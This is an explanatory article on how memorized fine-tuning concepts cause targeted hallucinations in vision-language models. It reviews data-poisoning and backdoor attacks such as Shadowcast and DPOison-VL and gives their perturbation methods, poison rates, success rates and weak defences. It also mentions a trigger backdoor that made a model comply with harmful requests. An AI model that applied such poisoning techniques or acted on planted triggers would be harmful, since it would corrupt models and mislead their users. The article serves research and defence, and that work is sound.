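# How memorized fine-tuning concepts cause hallucinations in vision-language models

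## Fine-tuning, memorization and hallucination in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Training one from scratch is expensive, so practitioners often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose such as reading medical images or counting objects. If a concept (a person, an object, a category or a claim that a caption can name) appears far more often in the fine-tuning data than in the images the model later receives, the model may report that concept in images that do not show it. For instance, a model fine-tuned on many photographs of Joe Biden might name him when the photograph shows someone else.

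In *Memory Makes The Poison*, Ho, Epa and colleagues (2025) attribute such errors to over-memorization, their term for models retaining the concepts of the fine-tuning data so strongly that they repeat them where they do not belong. (*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) instead uses the term for language models whose test accuracy holds steady during fine-tuning while the probability they give to the test text falls.) Testing Ho, Epa and colleagues' account requires some care because "memorization" covers several things that can occur separately, and fine-tuning does not alter every part of a model equally.

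### From image to answer

Most vision-language models join three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a connector converts those vectors into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. LLaVA, the model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, has about the simplest version of this design. Its encoder is CLIP, a network that earlier training had fitted to match pictures with captions. Its connector is a single matrix W. If Z stands for the encoder's output, the connector computes

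H = W · Z

and each vector in H, called a visual token, has the same length as the vectors that represent words. The language model can therefore process the visual tokens and the user's question as one sequence. Newer models elaborate on this without changing the outline. In Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector is a small neural network, and additional connectors feed features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. There are exceptions: Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey, describe Fuyu-8B, which has no pretrained encoder and projects patches of the image straight into the language model.

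The language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the sequence. Training uses the same probabilities. For an answer made of tokens x₁ to x_L, the model's probability of the whole answer is the product of

p(xᵢ | image, question, earlier answer tokens)

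over all positions, and training adjusts the weights to make that product larger for the reference answers. Nothing in this objective checks an answer against the picture. The image matters only so far as it helps to predict the reference words, and where the words are predictable without it, the model can reduce its training error without using the image much.

### Which parts fine-tuning changes

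Visual instruction tuning is fine-tuning on images paired with questions or instructions and model answers. The developers of LLaVA first trained only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. They kept the encoder's weights fixed in both stages, though later developers often train them too. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the general recipe as training the connector alone, then instruction tuning all parameters. It counts LLaVA as an example, which is not quite right because LLaVA's encoder was not trained.

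Freezing or training the vision encoder seems to make little difference to general accuracy. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B further in stages, and the model averaged 68.63% across six benchmarks with the encoder frozen and 68.42% with it trained. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are present in an image, it scored 87.42% and 87.18%, respectively. These results don't measure errors about one overrepresented concept, which a broad benchmark could easily miss.

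Many projects update only a small number of added weights, using a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here the rank, r, is the smaller dimension of each added matrix, and α scales the matrices' effect. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the two matrices added at rank 128 together hold about one million. *OnceSelect* (2026) applies this method to LLaVA, with rank 128 in the language model, a trainable connector and a frozen encoder. *Read Before You Use* (2026) restricts training further in Qwen3-VL, using rank 16 and freezing both the encoder and the connector.

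If the encoder is frozen, a photograph yields the same visual features before and after fine-tuning. So if the model begins to mention an umbrella that is not there, the change must lie downstream, in how the model turns those features into words. Even when the encoder is free to change, most of the learning seems to happen in the language model. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision on five tasks in sequence. Training only the language model raised accuracy on the task being learned by an average of 31.8 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for training only the encoder and 2.3 for training only the connector. It also lowered the model's performance on eight unrelated benchmarks by 23.3 points.

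### Three kinds of retention

Memorization here means that a model retains something specific to its training examples that it would not have learned without them. In *SoK*, a review of memorization in language models, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) describe it as "learning that involves only little generalization" and acknowledge that nobody has drawn a clear line between it and ordinary learning. Their taxonomy ranges from verbatim text, through facts and writing styles, to properties of the training data as a whole.

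Verbatim memorization is the narrowest kind. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tests for it by giving a language model the beginning of a training text and checking whether the model reproduces the rest exactly. The equivalent test for a vision-language model would supply a training image and the opening words of its caption.

A model can memorize a concept without memorizing any particular wording. This corresponds roughly to what Kirchenbauer and colleagues call factual memorization, in which a model reproduces the content of a training text in different words. For example, a model that has memorized Joe Biden as a concept can name him in a new photograph, using a sentence that is not in the training data. The person fine-tuning the model often wants this behavior, but it becomes a fault when the model also gives his name for images of other people.

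A raised prior is even less specific, because it makes a word or answer more probable whatever the image shows. Bai and colleagues report a familiar case in which models trained mostly on questions and answers that agree with the picture tend to answer "Yes" even when the right answer is "No". Zhu and colleagues trained a model to count objects, then had it caption ordinary pictures and recorded the highest probability it gave to any number word at each position in the caption. That probability climbed steeply when they had trained the whole language model, and it correlated closely with the loss of accuracy on unrelated benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.84). One such model produced the caption "There are 2 photos in the photo". It still recognized the objects in the pictures, but its answers had drifted towards counting.

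In principle, comparing answers across different images can distinguish concept memorization from a raised prior. A raised prior affects answers about a blank square as much as answers about a street scene, whereas a memorized concept should surface mainly on images that share something with the training pictures. Actual cases can fall in between. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a made-up text in which the colour vermilion stood for joy. The models then gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker for questions about countries or jobs, so the word had become more likely across a whole topic, but not equally across all topics.

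### Why repetition favours each

Repeating identical text favours verbatim memorization because each pass strengthens the same sequence of predictions. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, reviews research on memorization and concludes that verbatim memorization takes substantial repetition; apparent cases after a single exposure often turn out to be templates or common phrases. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages into the training data of language models between 0 and 256 times and found that models memorize a passage more strongly when the corpus is smaller. They studied text and pretraining, so applying the result to fine-tuning on images is an inference, but fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and a few hundred examples can make up a large part of one.

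When the pictures and captions vary and only the concept recurs, memorizing a single sentence can't reduce the error on all the examples, but learning to link certain visual features to a name can. The text experiments of Kirchenbauer and colleagues are consistent with this. Training on diverse documents about invented events improved a model's answers about those events more than training on bare lists of the same facts. When such documents made up 50% or 100% of each training batch, the models appeared to memorize the text verbatim with no visible period of generalization, so the researchers settled on 5%.

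The concept's share of the data is enough to produce the prior. Training raises a token's predicted probability where the token occurs in the reference answer and lowers it where it does not. A weight that raises a token's score equally in all contexts therefore stops changing when the token's average predicted probability matches its frequency in the data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) likewise notes that duplicated examples skew a model's output towards overrepresented content.

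A raised prior can produce hallucinations without any memorized example. Suppose the features of a blurry image are ten times as likely when there is no umbrella as when there is one. If umbrellas appear in 1% of the training images, a model that weighs this evidence correctly gives "umbrella" a probability of about 0.1%. If they appear in half of the training images, the probability rises to about 9%.

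The fine-tuning task also affects how much a model memorizes. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, used plagiarism-detection software to find training text in a language model's output. Fine-tuning on summarization raised the match rate from 13.98% to 22.33%, mostly through paraphrase, while fine-tuning on sentiment classification barely changed it (0.78% to 0.80%). They suspect that models memorize more of the input when the task requires more of its detail. If so, detailed captioning might behave like summarization, though they did not test images.

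### Hallucination, poisoning and backdoors

A vision-language model hallucinates when its answer states something the image does not show. Bai and colleagues divide hallucinations about objects into wrong categories (a bench that is not there), wrong attributes (white blossoms described as pink) and wrong relations (bystanders said to be watching someone). Leaving an object out does not count as a hallucination here. A targeted hallucination concerns one particular concept that an observer who knew the fine-tuning data could have predicted.

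Some targeted hallucinations are deliberate. In data poisoning, an attacker adds chosen examples to someone else's training data to change the resulting model's behaviour. Shadowcast, for example, is a poisoning attack that makes a model describe ordinary images of one concept as another. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small printed patch or an odd phrase, and only then gives the attacker's answer. Attackers often install backdoors by poisoning, but a poisoned model need not have a trigger. An error that appears only with a patch in the picture shows that the model has linked the patch to an answer, but it provides little evidence about whether the model reports a learned concept in ordinary photographs that don't contain it. A concept can also be overrepresented in training data without an attacker, as when a clinic fine-tunes a model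 on data from its own patients, most of whom have the same disease.

### Measuring the effect

If a model often reports umbrellas that aren't there after fine-tuning on umbrella pictures, that does not show that the pictures caused the errors. The model may have made the same mistake before, or fine-tuning on any data may have made it more prone to errors. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem with memorization. Following earlier work such as *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), it defines memorization as how much training on an example changes the model's performance on that example. Nobody can observe how the same model would have performed without that training, so the paper estimates this from examples the model never trained on. It assumes that performance on the two groups of examples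 would have changed by the same amount if the model had trained on neither.

The same logic gives a yardstick for targeted hallucination. Let h be the share of images without concept C in which a model names C. Measure h before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and for a control model fine-tuned on the same data without the extra examples of C. The effect of the extra examples is

(h after − h before) − (h control − h before)

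Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 captioned images, including 500 extra pictures of umbrellas, and fine-tunes a control model without the extra pictures. It tests both models and the original on 1,000 images without umbrellas. The original names an umbrella in 20 images (2%), the control in 50 (5%) and the model trained on the extra pictures in 170 (17%). The rate rose by 15 points with the extra pictures and by 3 without them, so the extra pictures account for 12 points. That difference doesn't depend on the original model's rate, because both fine-tuned models started from the same weights, but reporting the original rate shows that fine-tuning in general added 3 points.

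Several choices can distort the result. A control model with 500 fewer examples trains for fewer steps unless ordinary pictures replace them. A model will report more nonexistent umbrellas in pictures of rainy streets than in pictures of kitchens, so the test images need to be described. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so a single pair of models is weak evidence for a small effect.

### The causal claim

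The claim that memorization causes targeted hallucinations has two steps. Overrepresentation of C in the fine-tuning data leads the model to memorize C, and memorizing C leads the model to replay it on images without C. The yardstick relates only overrepresentation to hallucination, without testing whether memorization connects them. It would give the same 12 points if the umbrella pictures had merely raised the model's prior for the word "umbrella".

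To show that overrepresentation of a concept C causes memorization, an experimenter has to vary the number or share of C examples while keeping the rest of the training fixed. The experimenter also has to measure memorization by something other than the model's hallucinations, or the argument is circular. Showing that memorization causes false reports of C is harder, because repetition increases both and they would correlate anyway. Better evidence would be a drop in false reports after an intervention that weakens memorization without changing how often C appears in the data. The experimenter would also have to check that the false reports depend on what the image contains, to rule out a general shift in the model's prior toward C.

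This link may not always hold. Sun and colleagues measured how much training raised a keyword's probability in its original context (memorization) and in other contexts on the same topic (priming). Over the first five training steps, the two rose together in Google's PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma. When they discarded the largest 8% of the weight updates in PaLM-2, priming fell by a median of 96% while memorization stayed largely intact. Their models handled only text, but Zhu and colleagues found something comparable with images. When they trained only the self-attention projections, the weights that route information between positions in the sequence, the model learned to count, and the probability of number words in its ordinary captions stayed close to its initial value.

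## Experiments that plant a concept in the fine-tuning data

A researcher who plants a concept in a fine-tuning dataset knows the number of examples, what they show and when the model processes them. The researcher can therefore relate the amount of planted data to the resulting errors, which is much harder with a dataset someone else collected. Security researchers have done this with vision-language models while designing attacks. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that about 50 captioned photographs of Joe Biden, with pixel changes too small for a person to notice, could make a model name Biden in nearly every photograph of Donald Trump.

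### How Shadowcast works

The attack links an original concept, which is what the test image really shows, to a destination concept, which is what the attacker wants the model to say instead. Xu and colleagues tried four pairs:

| Original concept | Destination concept | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Who is this person? |
| Check engine light | Low fuel light | What does this warning light mean? |
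| Junk food (hamburgers and fries) | Healthy and nutritious food | Is the food in the image healthy? |
| Children playing video games | Activities good for physical health | Is this activity good for physical health? |

They call the first two label attacks because the destination is a name or category. The other two are persuasion attacks, in which the destination is a claim the model can elaborate on.

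Their threat model (what it assumes an attacker knows and can do) is fairly restrictive. The attacker can add some image-text pairs to the training data and has photographs of both concepts, but can't control the training or the finished model. In the grey-box version, the attacker also has a copy of the victim's vision encoder, which is realistic for models built on public encoders. In the black-box version, the attacker has to prepare the images with a different open model. In both versions, users later ask ordinary questions about unaltered photographs. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use the term "identity trigger" for this setup, in which the attacker may modify training data but doesn't change the test inputs.

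In a clean-label attack, the planted pairs also have to look correctly labelled to a human, so a photograph of Biden comes with a caption about Biden. A dirty-label attack would put Biden's name under photographs of Trump, and anyone who looked through the data could notice. Someone inspecting Shadowcast's data would find only an unusually large number of accurately captioned photographs of Biden, which an honest dataset could also contain.

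To caption the destination photographs, Xu and colleagues had one model describe them and another rephrase each description to state the destination concept explicitly. Without the rephrasing, the caption of a nutritious meal might list the vegetables but never mention health. The rephrasing also made the captions share much of their wording. For example, both of the sample Biden captions in the paper call him the current U.S. president.

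The deception is in the pixels. The attacker alters each destination photograph slightly, by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, so that the vision encoder's output for it moves close to its output for a photograph of the original concept. If F stands for the encoder, x_p for the planted image, x_d for the destination photograph and x_o for the original one, then

x_p ≈ x_d in pixels, but F(x_p) ≈ F(x_o) in features

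Xu and colleagues explain the attack through this mismatch. A planted photograph looks like Biden to a person, but the encoder turns it into features close to those of a picture of Trump. The language model receives only these features, and training pairs them with a caption about Biden. When a user later submits a real photograph of Trump, the encoder produces similar features and the language model identifies him as Biden.

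If this explanation is right, Shadowcast is a hidden form of mislabelling. The model would be generalizing reasonably from false examples, and the number of Biden captions would matter only because each one repeats the false association. Memorization could also cause the same error. A model trained on 50 captions about Biden might memorize him as a concept and name him whenever it sees a politician in a suit, regardless of the pixel changes. Xu and colleagues did not train a model on the same photographs and captions without the pixel changes, which would have been necessary to separate the two explanations.

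### Results on the four tasks

Xu and colleagues mainly attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They fine-tuned it for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on 3,500 images with detailed descriptions, plus 5 to 200 planted pairs. They froze the vision encoder and trained the language model with LoRA. For each task, they tested the model on 200 new photographs of the original concept. The attack success rate is the share of those photographs that the model describes as the destination concept. In the label tasks, an answer counted as a success only if it named the destination concept and left out the original one.

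Thirty planted pairs, a poison rate (planted examples divided by clean ones) of 0.86%, were enough for a success rate above 60%. Above 50 pairs, or 1.4%, the success rate exceeded 95% for Trump-to-Biden and 80% for the warning lights. The model's scores barely changed on GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday scenes, and on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

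The stable benchmark scores show that the planted pairs did not damage the model's vision in general. They are weaker evidence of whether the model had become more likely to name Biden whatever the image showed, since neither benchmark tests the naming of politicians. The experiments did not test the poisoned model on photographs of other people, which would have been more informative. If it had also named Biden when shown a French senator, for example, that would have shown that the error extended well beyond the features of Trump's face.

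Some of the printed answers suggest that the model retained the wording of planted captions as well as the concept. A model trained with 100 planted pairs gave the same sentence for two different photographs of Trump, calling him the current U.S. president Joe Biden and saying he was dressed in a suit and tie. One of the planted captions describes Biden in nearly the same words. This looks more like a learned phrase than a separate misreading of each face, although two selected examples can't show how often it happened.

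The persuasion tasks are harder to interpret. An answer can call food healthy in many ways, so Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to label whether each answer agreed with the destination concept. Human evaluators' labels matched its labels 99% of the time on 270 answers per task. But a model fine-tuned only on the clean data described video gaming as good for physical health for about half of the test images. The planted pairs can therefore account for at most about 50 percentage points of the success rate on that task.

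The test questions for both persuasion tasks can also be answered yes or no, and "yes" is always the attacker's answer, so a model that had only become more agreeable would score well. And calling video games healthy is a doubtful opinion about an activity rather than a false description of the picture. In one example, the poisoned model correctly recognized that the child was playing video games, then praised the games for improving reflexes and motor skills. If the features alone had misled the model, one might expect it to have mistaken the scene for a game of soccer.

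The food task produced clearer hallucinations. Where the clean model identified a hamburger and french fries, the poisoned model described fresh vegetables, including broccoli in one case, and explained which nutrients they supplied. Evaluators rated the poisoned models' answers as coherent in both persuasion tasks, but rated the answers about food as slightly less relevant to the image than the clean model's, perhaps because they described vegetables that weren't there.

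### How much exposure 50 examples amount to

Fifty examples sounds like very little, but the whole fine-tuning run was short. With 50 planted pairs, the dataset has 3,550 examples. LLaVA-1.5 processed them in batches of 128 and updated its weights once per batch:

3,550 / 128 ≈ 27.7, or 28 updates

50 × 128 / 3,550 ≈ 1.8 planted examples per batch

If the order is random, about 23 or 24 of the 28 batches contain at least one planted example, so most training steps push the model towards Biden's name. With 30 planted pairs, the average is 1.1 per batch and about 19 batches contain at least one, while 5 pairs can appear in at most 5 batches. With 200 pairs, the top of the range, the average is about 7 per batch.

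The model was also trained on each planted pair only once. Verbatim memorization usually takes many repetitions, so a single pass over 50 different captions is unlikely to produce it. The concept was repeated across the captions, along with stock phrases that the rephrasing had introduced. If memorization explains the result, the model most likely memorized the concept, perhaps along with a few of the phrases.

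The same number of exposures can have different effects on different models. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment on MiniGPT-v2, which they trained for two epochs and at a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Over the two epochs, 50 planted pairs gave 100 exposures in about 56 updates. The success rate exceeded 50% on all four tasks, but LLaVA-1.5 had passed a higher threshold on the label tasks with half as many exposures.

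### Where the effect weakened

Xu and colleagues tried three phrasings of the prompt for each task, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning data, and the attack worked with all of them. This is evidence against the narrowest form of memorization, in which the model would repeat an answer only after a question it had seen in fine-tuning.

In the black-box tests, the researchers prepared the planted images with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2, whose encoders differ from LLaVA-1.5's, and then trained LLaVA-1.5 on them. Success rates were lower overall but still rose with the number of planted pairs, except on the junk food task with images prepared with MiniGPT-v2.

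In these tests, only the pixel changes differed, while the captions and the visible content of the photographs stayed the same. If memorizing the captions fully explained the results, the attacker's choice of encoder should not have mattered, and more captions about healthy food should always have produced more false claims about hamburgers. Neither was true, so the pixel changes contributed something, though how much is less clear. The attack's remaining success could come from perturbations that fool both encoders, which is Xu and colleagues' explanation, or from a memorized concept that needs no perturbation.

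Compressing all the training images as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, stopped the attack on only one of the four tasks. Randomly resizing and cropping the images during training did not stop it on any. An attacker who anticipated either kind of processing could partly offset its effect, with higher success rates in most of the compression tests and stronger results under cropping. The images' visible content again hardly changed, so the failure on one task under compression fits the feature explanation better than the memorization one, while the three successes fit either.

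### Number or share

Xu and colleagues used the same 3,500 clean pairs throughout, so the number of planted pairs and their share of the data rose together, and the results cannot show which matters. If the number matters, 50 planted pairs should work about as well among 350,000 clean pairs as among 3,500, but an attacker would need 5,000 if the share matters.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of planted documents mattered far more in text models than their share of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. The largest model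 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to Shadowcast in scale. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions and answers in English, some of which they altered so that a trigger led to an answer in German. At all three sizes, it took between 50 and 90 altered examples for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time. The share of altered examples needed fell from 5–9% of the smallest dataset to less than 0.1% of the largest. In a similar experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. According to the curve they fitted to those results, a hundredfold increase in the data raises the number of planted examples needed by only three or four, although they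 caution that other curves might fit as well.

However, the number needed depended on how the model was trained. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo sixteenfold, the number of planted examples needed for 80% success dropped from 90 to 20. Planting all the examples at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed because the clean data that followed erased the behaviour. When they put more planted examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to make a certain number of successive updates on planted data. If so, spreading 50 examples over 23 batches, as Shadowcast's training did, should work better than putting them all in one.

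These were backdoors, though, and a trigger phrase has an advantage that Joe Biden lacks: it appears nowhere in the clean data, so no clean example teaches the model to respond to it differently. A rough calculation shows why this matters. In plain gradient descent, and as long as the weights change only a little, the contributions of individual examples approximately add up. Suppose that each planted example pushes the model towards the wrong answer by an average amount a, and that each clean example that bears on the same question pushes it back by b. After the model has processed n_p planted examples and n_c relevant clean ones, its preference for the wrong answer has changed by about

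(η / B) · (n_p · a − n_c · b)

where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. For a rare trigger, n_c is close to zero and only the number of planted examples counts. For a concept that the clean data also cover, the planted examples have to outweigh the clean ones, and the relevant share is their share of the examples about that concept.

*Nightshade* (2023), a paper on poisoning text-to-image models, makes essentially this argument. An attacker who wants to corrupt one concept has to offset only the clean examples of that concept and related ones, which are a tiny part of a training set with hundreds of millions of images. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) studies text models that bring up a chosen topic without any trigger. It found that success depended on the share of planted examples in the whole dataset, since 2,000 among 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 among 10,000. This fits the same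 argument if the planted data make the model more likely to mention the topic in general, because every clean answer that doesn't mention it then reduces that tendency.

Shadowcast is probably closer to the trigger case than one would expect from its 1.4% share of planted pairs. A general set of 3,500 captioned images is unlikely to contain many photographs of Trump or Biden, so the planted pairs may have been almost the only examples about either man. They would have much less effect in a set of news photographs. The published results can't confirm this, but a simple experiment could test it by keeping the planted pairs at 50 and varying first the total amount of clean data, then the number of correctly captioned pictures of Trump.

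### Planting a concept through preferences

Many developers follow visual instruction tuning with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For an image, a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, it computes the margin

m = log [p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]

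where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before the training. The method then adjusts the weights to reduce −log σ(β · m). Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as m grows, that is, as the model comes to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than it did at the start.

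In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) tested whether an attacker could plant a concept at this stage using only correct preferences. A planted example might contain a photograph of Biden, the question "Who is this person?", a chosen answer naming Biden and a rejected answer naming Trump. They altered the photograph imperceptibly so that a training step on this correct preference would also make the model less likely to prefer the right answer for photographs of Trump. The attacker needs the victim's starting weights, while Shadowcast requires only its encoder. Two other tasks aimed to make the model call red cars blue and red traffic lights green.

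The clean data consisted of 12,283 preference pairs, so a poison rate of 2% means about 246 planted pairs, or about 1.3 per batch of 64. That density is close to Shadowcast's, but the run was much longer, with about 390 updates and nearly 500 exposures to planted pairs over two epochs. On Qwen3-VL-2B, Jian and Yang report success rates of 79.8% for Trump-to-Biden and 98.0% for the traffic lights at a 2% poison rate, and 66.5% for the cars at 5%. The model still answered correctly on most pictures of Biden, blue cars and green lights.

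They also repeated Shadowcast's junk food task. With 2% planted pairs, the success rate was 97.0% on Qwen3-VL-2B, 87.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B, and 48.5% on InternVL3.5-8B. Increasing the planted pairs to 5% raised the InternVL3.5-8B rate to 73.5%. Larger models were not consistently harder or easier to mislead.

Success generally rose with the poison rate between 1% and 8%. Longer training did not remove the effect. In five-epoch runs at 8%, the success rates for Biden and the traffic lights were high by the second epoch and remained high, while the rate for cars peaked in the second epoch and then declined somewhat. Jian and Yang also derive a condition that guarantees the model will learn to prefer the wrong answers on average. The poison rate it requires falls when each planted pair has a stronger effect and rises when the clean data counteract that effect, as in the rough calculation above.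 Their proof assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used the AdamW optimizer, so the condition cannot predict the poison rates needed in practice.

Their defence tests had mixed results. When they randomly resized or cropped the planted images, the success rate still reached about 90% for Trump-to-Biden with 3% planted pairs and a similar level for the traffic lights with 4%. JPEG compression kept the rate for cars low even with a high share of planted pairs, but it only raised the share needed for the traffic lights and did little against Trump-to-Biden. They also tried three methods that flag images with unusual features. Flagging 10% of the training images at random would catch about 10% of the planted ones. At that rate, the best of the three methods caught 8.5% or 12.9%, depending on the encoder, and the other two caught about 1% or less.

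The control experiments are the most informative about memorization. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen3-VL-2B, with planted pairs at 2% for Biden and the traffic lights and 5% for the cars.

| Training data | Trump called Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean preference data only | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Honest pairs, random pixel noise | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
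| Honest pairs, features matched as in Shadowcast | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Honest pairs, DPOison-VL's pixel changes | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Chosen and rejected answers openly swapped | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

In the second row, the model trained on hundreds of examples that favoured Biden over Trump, but it still almost never identified Trump as Biden. Jian and Yang made a closer comparison by training three other models on the same selected pairs, with and without the pixel changes they had prepared on Qwen3-VL-2B. The success rate was at most 0.5% on every task with unaltered images and ranged from 12.5% to 59.0% with altered ones.

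The models did learn from preference training with the unaltered pairs. InternVL3.5-1B, which often refuses to identify people, correctly named Biden in 15.0% of his photographs before the training and 46.5% afterwards, but it misidentified Trump as Biden in only 0.5% of cases. Some of that gain may come from the rest of the preference data, but a model can apparently become much more likely to name a person in his own photographs without naming him in someone else's.

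This is fairly strong evidence that overrepresentation alone did not cause the errors in DPOison-VL, but it is weaker evidence about Shadowcast. Jian and Yang used a learning rate one-tenth of the peak rate in Shadowcast's LLaVA-1.5 runs, and each of their planted examples explicitly contrasted the two men instead of just describing one of them. More than half of their clean data (7,111 pairs) also came from a set designed to discourage models from reporting absent objects, which may have suppressed the replay that a memorized concept would produce. Because of these differences, the poor results of Shadowcast's feature matching in the third row are only weak evidence against the explanation behind the method, since the training stage may have caused the failure.

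## Experiments that separate the memorized concept from the image perturbation

A researcher could test what Shadowcast's pixel changes contribute by fine-tuning two models on the same photographs and captions of Biden, altering the photographs for only one model. If both models then name Biden in pictures of Trump, the attack does not need the pixel changes. If only the model trained on altered photographs does so, extra exposure to Biden is not enough to cause the error. Ho and colleagues attribute the attack mainly to the exposure rather than the perturbation, writing that "the dominant driver is over-memorization of injected concepts."

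### Ho and colleagues' diagnosis

Ho and colleagues reject the explanation that had been standard, which Xu and colleagues proposed. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise describes Shadowcast as using the model's vision encoder to introduce noise into images. According to Ho and colleagues, this explanation led defenders to rely on purification, which tries to remove the noise from the images and has not worked so far.

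The paper reports that vision-language models tend to over-memorize the concepts in their fine-tuning data and then hallucinate them. It also reports, based on a comparison with text-only language models, that multimodal data (images together with text) makes memorization worse. The text of the paper's public project page does not give the models, the number of planted examples, the measure of memorization or the success rates behind either finding, so readers cannot use it to estimate how large the effects are.

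The page also states the main claim in a weaker and a stronger form. Its summary says that over-memorization "significantly amplifies" the models' vulnerability, which could be true even if the attack failed completely without the pixel changes. The abstract's phrase "dominant driver" implies that most of the attack's success would remain without them. Only the stronger claim contradicts Xu and colleagues.

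Ho and colleagues' citation gives the year 2025 and a link to OpenReview, which hosts papers during and after peer review, but no conference or journal. Xu and colleagues published Shadowcast in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Furong Huang of the University of Maryland co-wrote both papers, so the new diagnosis comes partly from someone who knows the attack well, but it is not an independent check.

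The failure of purification is weaker evidence for memorization than it may seem, because a purifier can leave the harmful part of the noise in place. One way to check is to compare the encoder's outputs. Let x_d be the original photograph of Biden, x_p the altered version and x_c the version after purification. Then

r = ‖F(x_c) − F(x_d)‖ / ‖F(x_p) − F(x_d)‖

measures how much of the shift in features survives. If r is close to 0, the purified photograph looks like an ordinary picture of Biden to the encoder, and an attack that still succeeds is strong evidence for memorization. If r is close to 1, the purifier has accomplished little and the result favours neither explanation.

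Research on backdoors gives another reason for caution. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that changing pixels had little effect on the planted link between a trigger and an answer. Flattening the model's visual attention weights, which determine how much each part of the image contributes to the answer, broke the link. The researchers made both changes while the finished model was answering questions, whereas a defence against Shadowcast cleans the training images. Still, the result shows that an error can depend on what the model sees and yet resist pixel-level cleaning.

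### What a sound ablation needs

An ablation is an experiment that removes one ingredient and keeps the rest. Let s(0) be the rate at which a model fine-tuned on clean data calls Trump Biden, s_u(n) the rate after adding n unaltered pairs, and s_a(n) the rate after adding the same n pairs with altered images. The total effect of the attack is

s_a(n) − s(0) = [s_u(n) − s(0)] + [s_a(n) − s_u(n)]

The first bracket is what the unaltered examples do by themselves, and the second is what the pixel changes add.

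The split can change a lot with the number of planted pairs, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Suppose that s(0) is zero and that 50 planted pairs give a success rate of 95% with altered images and 10% without, so the pixel changes add 85 percentage points. If 200 pairs give 100% and 90%, the pixel changes add only 10 points. A researcher who tested only 200 pairs would conclude that the pixel changes hardly mattered, although they accounted for most of the success with 50.

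Adding random noise of the same strength to the photographs would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. A more informative control would alter the photographs of Biden so that their features match those of bicycles, while keeping the captions about Biden. If the attack works by falsely linking image features to a name, the model should identify Biden in pictures of bicycles and continue to recognize Trump. If it works by memorization, the model should still misidentify Trump as Biden.

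The choice of test images also matters. The table shows roughly what each explanation implies for a model trained on the unaltered or altered pairs.

| Test images | False link created by pixel changes | Memorized concept | Raised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Errors only after training on altered images | Errors after both kinds of training | Errors after both kinds of training |
| Other politicians | Few errors, except where the encoder's output is close to that for Trump | Errors after both kinds of training | Errors after both kinds of training |
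| Kitchens, landscapes, blank squares | Few errors | Few errors | More mentions of Biden than before |

The question "Who is this person?" would not work for the last row because it presupposes a person, so the researcher would have to ask for a description. Recording when the model names neither man would also help, because Shadowcast's scoring counted an answer such as "a politician in a suit" as a failure even if the model had stopped recognizing Trump.

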